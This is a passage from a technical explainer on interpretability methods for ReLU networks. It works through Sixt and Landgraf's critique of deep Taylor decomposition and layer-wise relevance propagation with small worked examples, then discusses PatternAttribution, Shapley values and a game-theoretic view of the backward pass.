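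The proof holds the root points fixed and works down from the output, where the relevance is the output itself and the two regions coincide. One layer down, the formula for $R_j$ contains the slopes of the relevances above. Crossing a boundary in the upper network changes these slopes, and the layer's own thresholds add more boundaries. Each step can therefore shrink the region but not enlarge it.

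A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows how restrictive the condition is:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. The linear region containing $x = 2$ is all inputs above 1. The output is 1 everywhere in that region, so the region contains no root.

The hidden biases here are 0 and −1, so they meet the requirement that biases be zero or negative. In Sixt and Landgraf's counterexample with biases of −1, the origin was unusable, but each active neuron still had a usable root at its threshold. A whole network, however, may have no usable root.

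However, the proposition applies to all the relevances of a layer together, while deep Taylor decomposition gives each neuron its own root point. At $x = 2$, the hidden activations are 2 and 1, and expanding the output at zero activations gives them relevances of 2 and −1. As a function of the input, the first neuron's relevance is $\max(0, x)$, which is linear for all positive $x$, so its root at 0 is valid even though it lies outside the network's linear region. The second neuron has a valid root at 1. The input then receives a relevance of $2 - 1 = 1$, which equals the entire output.

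Separate root points can therefore avoid the restriction in a network with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, a neuron's relevance depends on all the layers above it, so it usually has many more boundaries, and separate root points help less.

### Fixed root points

The second proposition covers root points that stay where they are when the input changes slightly. The exact recursion then gives

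$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

plus a constant that is zero if the relevance at $\tilde{x}$ is zero. With $\tilde{x} = 0$, this is gradient×input.

The slopes $\partial R_k / \partial a_j$ are constant within a linear region. If the root points are also fixed, $R_j$ depends only on $a_j$ and has slope $\sum_k \partial R_k / \partial a_j$, which is the derivative of the total relevance in the layer above with respect to $a_j$. The total relevance at the top is $f$, so repeating this step down to the input gives the gradient of $f$ by the chain rule.

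Sixt and Landgraf consider fixed root points sensible, since a user would have to find only one for each linear region. But this choice brings back the unstable gradient that the layer-wise approach was supposed to avoid.

The formula also assumes that all neurons in a layer share one root point. In the network above, the hidden neurons have fixed roots at 0 and 1, and the input receives a relevance of 1. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so the formula would give zero for any $\tilde{x}$. Fixed root points give a result based on the gradient only when the neurons in a layer share them, as they do when LRP-0 uses the origin throughout a network without biases.

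### Root points that move with the input

The root points of the w²-rule, the z⁺-rule and LRP-γ depend on the activations. In that case, the derivative of a relevance has an additional term:

$$\frac{\partial R_j}{\partial a_{j'}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial R_k}{\partial a_j}\Big(\delta_{jj'} - \frac{\partial \tilde{a}^{(k)}_j}{\partial a_{j'}}\Big),$$

where $\delta_{jj'}$ is 1 if $j = j'$ and 0 otherwise. This follows from the product rule, because the slope in front of the bracket is constant within a linear region. Sixt and Landgraf's third proposition inserts the result into the formula for the next layer down.

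The additional term describes how the root point moves when the activations change. The theory places no limit on this movement, so the user can choose it and thereby change the relevances in lower layers. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory could justify any explanation and is therefore "clearly insufficient". They do not construct an example, but a small network is enough to show the effect.

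Let two hidden neurons copy the inputs, $a_1 = \max(0, x_1)$ and $a_2 = \max(0, x_2)$, and let the output be $\max(0, a_1 + a_2 - 4)$. At the input $(3, 3)$, the output is 2. The output neuron's root points are all the pairs of activations that add up to 4, and one way of choosing among them is

$$\tilde{a} = \big(2 + \kappa (a_1 - 3),\; 2 - \kappa (a_1 - 3)\big).$$

At the actual input the root point is $(2, 2)$ whatever the value of $\kappa$, and both hidden neurons have a relevance of 1. The number $\kappa$ only controls how the root point would move if $a_1$ changed. As functions of the inputs, the two relevances are

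$$R_1 = x_1 - 2 - \kappa (x_1 - 3), \qquad R_2 = x_2 - 2 + \kappa (x_1 - 3).$$

The last step expands both functions, reaching the root of $R_2$ by changing the two inputs equally.

| $\kappa$ | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 3 | −1 |

The network is symmetric in its inputs, which have the same value, yet the explanation can be skewed towards one of them by almost any amount. All the root points in the table have non-negative coordinates and satisfy the condition on linear regions. With $\kappa = 3$, the first input receives 0.75 of relevance through the second hidden neuron. No connection joins the two, so this relevance comes entirely from the way the root point moves.

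### Smooth activation functions

ReLU networks have linear regions because a ReLU has a kink. A smooth activation function such as softplus, $\log(1 + e^z)$, has no kink, so a root point could lie anywhere. But the function is curved, so a first-order expansion only approximates it.

The fourth proposition identifies another problem. Since $R_j$ contains the slope of $R_k$, expanding $R_j$ requires the derivative of that slope, which is a second derivative. The next layer requires a third derivative, and a network with $n$ layers requires derivatives of order $n$. In the proof, the product rule produces these terms for every network, but they vanish for ReLU networks because the slopes are constant within a linear region. Nobody knows how such long chains of derivatives behave, and Sixt and Landgraf note that the terms would also appear in transformers.

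The extra derivatives appear only when the root point depends on the input. If the root point is fixed, the slope there is constant, even in a softplus network, so its derivative with respect to the input is zero.

### Checking where the root points fall

Sixt and Landgraf also tested whether the root points of common rules lie in the input's linear region. Their network had three linear layers, each followed by a ReLU, with ten inputs and ten neurons per layer. They gave it random weights and non-positive biases and did not train it, reasoning that one network is enough to disprove a general claim.

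They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the network's output exceeded 0.1, and computed root points for LRP-0, LRP-γ with $\gamma = 1$, the w²-rule and the z⁺-rule. They then compared the network's gradient at each root point with its gradient at the input. Two points in the same linear region must have equal gradients, but points in different regions can have equal gradients too, so the test is lenient.

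None of the four rules gave every root point the same gradient as the input. With LRP-γ, 38.70 percent of the root points had the same gradient. In another check, 13.85 percent gave exactly the same network output as the input, so moving to them cannot account for the output. Sixt and Landgraf expect more complex networks to do worse because they have more linear regions.

It is unclear from the printed pseudocode which points the experiment tested. In the relevance model, the distance to the root in multiples of the direction $v$ is $t = z_k / \sum_j w_{jk} v_j$, where $z_k$ is the neuron's weighted sum. The pseudocode replaces $z_k$ with the neuron's relevance $R_k$, which gives the same distance only if the relevance equals the neuron's activation.

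The example neuron from the derivation of the rules has inputs $(1, 2, 1)$, weights $(3, -1, 1)$ and an output of 2. If its relevance is 1, the relevance model under the z⁺-rule halves the slope and has its root at $(0.5, 2, 0.5)$. The pseudocode keeps the full slope and stops at $(0.75, 2, 0.75)$, where the neuron still outputs 1. Both versions give messages of 0.75, 0 and 0.25. If the relevance is 4, the pseudocode moves past the threshold to $(0, 2, 0)$, where the neuron is inactive.

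Sixt and Landgraf checked their implementation against Captum, a software library for explanation methods, and the results differed by less than $10^{-8}$. This agreement confirms the messages but not the positions of the root points, since different positions can give the same messages. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, its percentages do not describe the root points of the relevance model. For a neuron without relevance, the pseudocode also leaves the reference point at the input, which might explain some of the identical outputs.

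### What carries over to the relevance model

The relevance model represents the rest of the network only by the constant $c_k$, so its only boundary is the neuron's own threshold. A root point on that threshold is valid regardless of where the linear regions of the whole network lie. The first proposition therefore does not restrict this root point, and the experiment tests a condition that this expansion does not require.

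The relevance model also avoids the arbitrary results of the third proposition. In the network with the moving root point, both hidden neurons have an activation of 3 and a relevance of 1, so $c_1$ and $c_2$ are $1/3$ for every $\kappa$. The relevance models are $a_1/3$ and $a_2/3$, and each input receives a relevance of 1. All three rows of the table become identical because the model omits the root point's movement.

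The second proposition still applies to LRP-0, which gives gradient×input in a bias-free network under either approach. High-order derivatives no longer accumulate because the backward pass treats $c_k$ as a constant, but each expansion still has an error if the activation function is smooth.

The drawback of this defence is that the expansion is exact for the model, which can differ substantially from the network between the input and the root point. It did so in the example neuron, where the true factor $c_1$ for the first input fell from 1.5 to zero.

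The exact recursion severely restricts the choice of root points. The relevance model allows convenient ones but only approximates the network. Sixt and Landgraf's objection to a constant $c_k$ therefore matters more for LRP in practice than the rest of their critique. A direct test would move the activations part of the way to the root point, recompute the upper layers and compare the true relevance with $a_k c_k$. Users can at least measure the error of the trained min-max model.

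### How much freedom remains

Sixt (2024) later summarised the verdict in a thesis on interpretability, concluding that deep Taylor decomposition either leaves the explanation underdetermined or reduces to gradient×input. The relevance model is also underdetermined, though less severely than the exact recursion. It cannot send relevance to an input that has no connection to the neuron, but it can justify any division among the inputs that do. To give input $j$ a share $s_j$ of the relevance, choose the direction

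$$v_j = \frac{s_j}{w_{jk}}.$$

Each product $w_{jk} v_j$ is then $s_j$, and if the shares add up to 1, the general rule returns exactly this division.

Limits on the root point narrow the choice. For the example neuron, suppose each coordinate of the root point must lie between zero and the actual activation. The first input can then receive any relevance from 1 to 3, the second from −2 to 0 and the third from 0 to 1, as long as the total is 2. Ruling out negative relevance fixes the second value at 0 but still allows divisions such as $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(2, 0, 0)$. The z⁺-rule gives $(1.5, 0, 0.5)$ because it reduces all inputs with positive weights by the same proportion. This convention is reasonable, but the Taylor theorem does not require it.

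Distance does not determine which rule to use either. The non-negative root point nearest to this neuron's input is the one the w²-rule uses, but LRP's developers do not recommend that rule for hidden layers.

The theory gives even less guidance on choosing rules by depth. The derivation distinguishes layers only by the range of their possible inputs, which is the same for all hidden layers that receive ReLU activations. The derivation alone therefore cannot explain why LRP-0 should be used closer to the output than LRP-γ.

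### Learning the direction from data

Sixt and Landgraf see no way to repair the theory. They recommend methods with a simpler motivation, such as testing which information can be deleted without changing the output. Other researchers have kept the backward pass and added a principle for dividing each neuron's relevance.

PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and colleagues published in 2018, learns the root points from data. In its simplest linear form, the direction is the covariance between each input and the neuron's weighted sum,

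$$v_j = \text{cov}(a_j, z_k),$$

computed over many examples. The idea is to move only along the part of the input that varies with what the neuron detects.

Suppose a neuron has weights $(1, -1)$. Its first input is a signal plus background and its second is the background alone, so it outputs the signal. With a signal of 2 and a background of 3, the inputs are $(5, 3)$. If signal and background vary independently in the data, only the first input covaries with the output. The direction is therefore $(1, 0)$, and the root point is $(3, 3)$, the input with the signal removed. The first input gets all the relevance, which is 2, while LRP-0 would give 5 to the first input and −3 to the second.

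This determines the direction once the user has chosen the data and the form of the estimate. But the same neuron can then have different explanations for the same input, depending on those choices. If the signal tends to be stronger where the background is stronger, the covariances might be 1.5 and 0.5, and the relevances become 3 and −1. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether the explanation should describe only the network or also its data.

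Sixt and colleagues found that PatternAttribution, like the z⁺-rule, gives explanations that do not depend on the parameters of later layers. Learning the directions therefore does not guarantee that the heatmap depends on the class.

### Requirements with a unique solution

By contrast, four requirements completely determine Shapley values. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable inputs must receive equal shares, an input that never changes the result must receive nothing, and the shares for a sum of two functions must be the sums of the separate shares. Sixt and Landgraf point out that deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable set of axioms. It does require conservation and positivity, but many rules satisfy both.

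An input's Shapley value is the average change it causes when the inputs are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. The example neuron has three inputs, so there are six orders, and absent inputs are set to zero. The inhibiting second input changes nothing when it comes first, because the ReLU already outputs zero, but lowers the output by 2 when it comes last. The Shapley values of the three inputs are 2.33, −1.17 and 0.83.

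These Shapley values also correspond to a permitted root point, $(0.22, 0.83, 0.17)$. Such a root point exists for any active ReLU neuron with non-negative inputs and no bias. Adding an input to such a neuron never changes the output by more than that input's own contribution, so each coordinate of the root point lies between zero and the actual activation. The Taylor theory therefore allows the Shapley division but gives no reason to prefer it to LRP-γ or the z⁺-rule.

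The axioms leave the reference value for an absent input to the user. Applying them exactly takes a lot of computation because the number of input combinations doubles with every input, and Sixt and Landgraf mention that common approximations assume independent inputs. The axioms determine a unique attribution only for the function being explained. Distributing relevance according to Shapley values at each neuron does not generally produce the Shapley values of the whole network. If the axioms did determine the rule for every neuron, the rule would be the same at every depth, which would exclude composites.

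### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes relevance propagation as a game between two players. It builds on a 2025 proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of such a game.

Play starts at the output neuron. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues. A player who continues receives the neuron's bias as a payoff, and play moves to a random neuron in the layer below, with probabilities proportional to the sizes of the weights. If the weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. With optimal play, the gradient of the output with respect to an input is the difference between two weighted counts of visits to that input, one for each player.

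In a second version, the players choose the route themselves and receive a bonus for spreading their choices. A parameter $\tau$, called the temperature, sets the size of this bonus. Among the positive contributions to neuron $k$, the probability of moving to neuron $j$ is then

$$p_j = \frac{(a_j w_{jk}^+)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{j'} (a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau = 1$, these are the shares of the z⁺-rule, and including the negative contributions gives the whole LRP-αβ family. The example neuron, with positive contributions of 3 and 1, divides a relevance of 2 into 1.5 and 0.5 at $\tau = 1$, and into 1.8 and 0.2 at $\tau = 0.5$. The stabiliser $\varepsilon$ becomes an option to leave the game.

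The game accounts for LRP-αβ with a positive $\beta$, which the Taylor theory could not do because the rule often has no permitted root point. Fixing the game and its parameters also determines the route probabilities, because the optimal strategies are then unique except for ties at neurons with zero activation.

This uniqueness is weaker than that of Shapley values, because *Playing the Network Backward* designs its games to reproduce known rules. The user still has to choose $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$. The z⁺-rule is the optimal strategy for one setting, but that does not make its heatmaps more sensitive to the class.

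The game does offer a new way to compare explanations, by measuring the distance between the distributions of routes that produced them. In a test that gradually replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, this distance separated the trained network from the randomised versions even when their heatmaps looked similar. The framework also suggests variants of existing rules, such as ones that avoid routes through neurons whose activations are sensitive to input noise. On the image transformer ViT-B/16, one variant of LRP-αβ located objects better than all the methods it was compared with. But the game defined only the range of possible variants, and localisation scores helped determine the settings.
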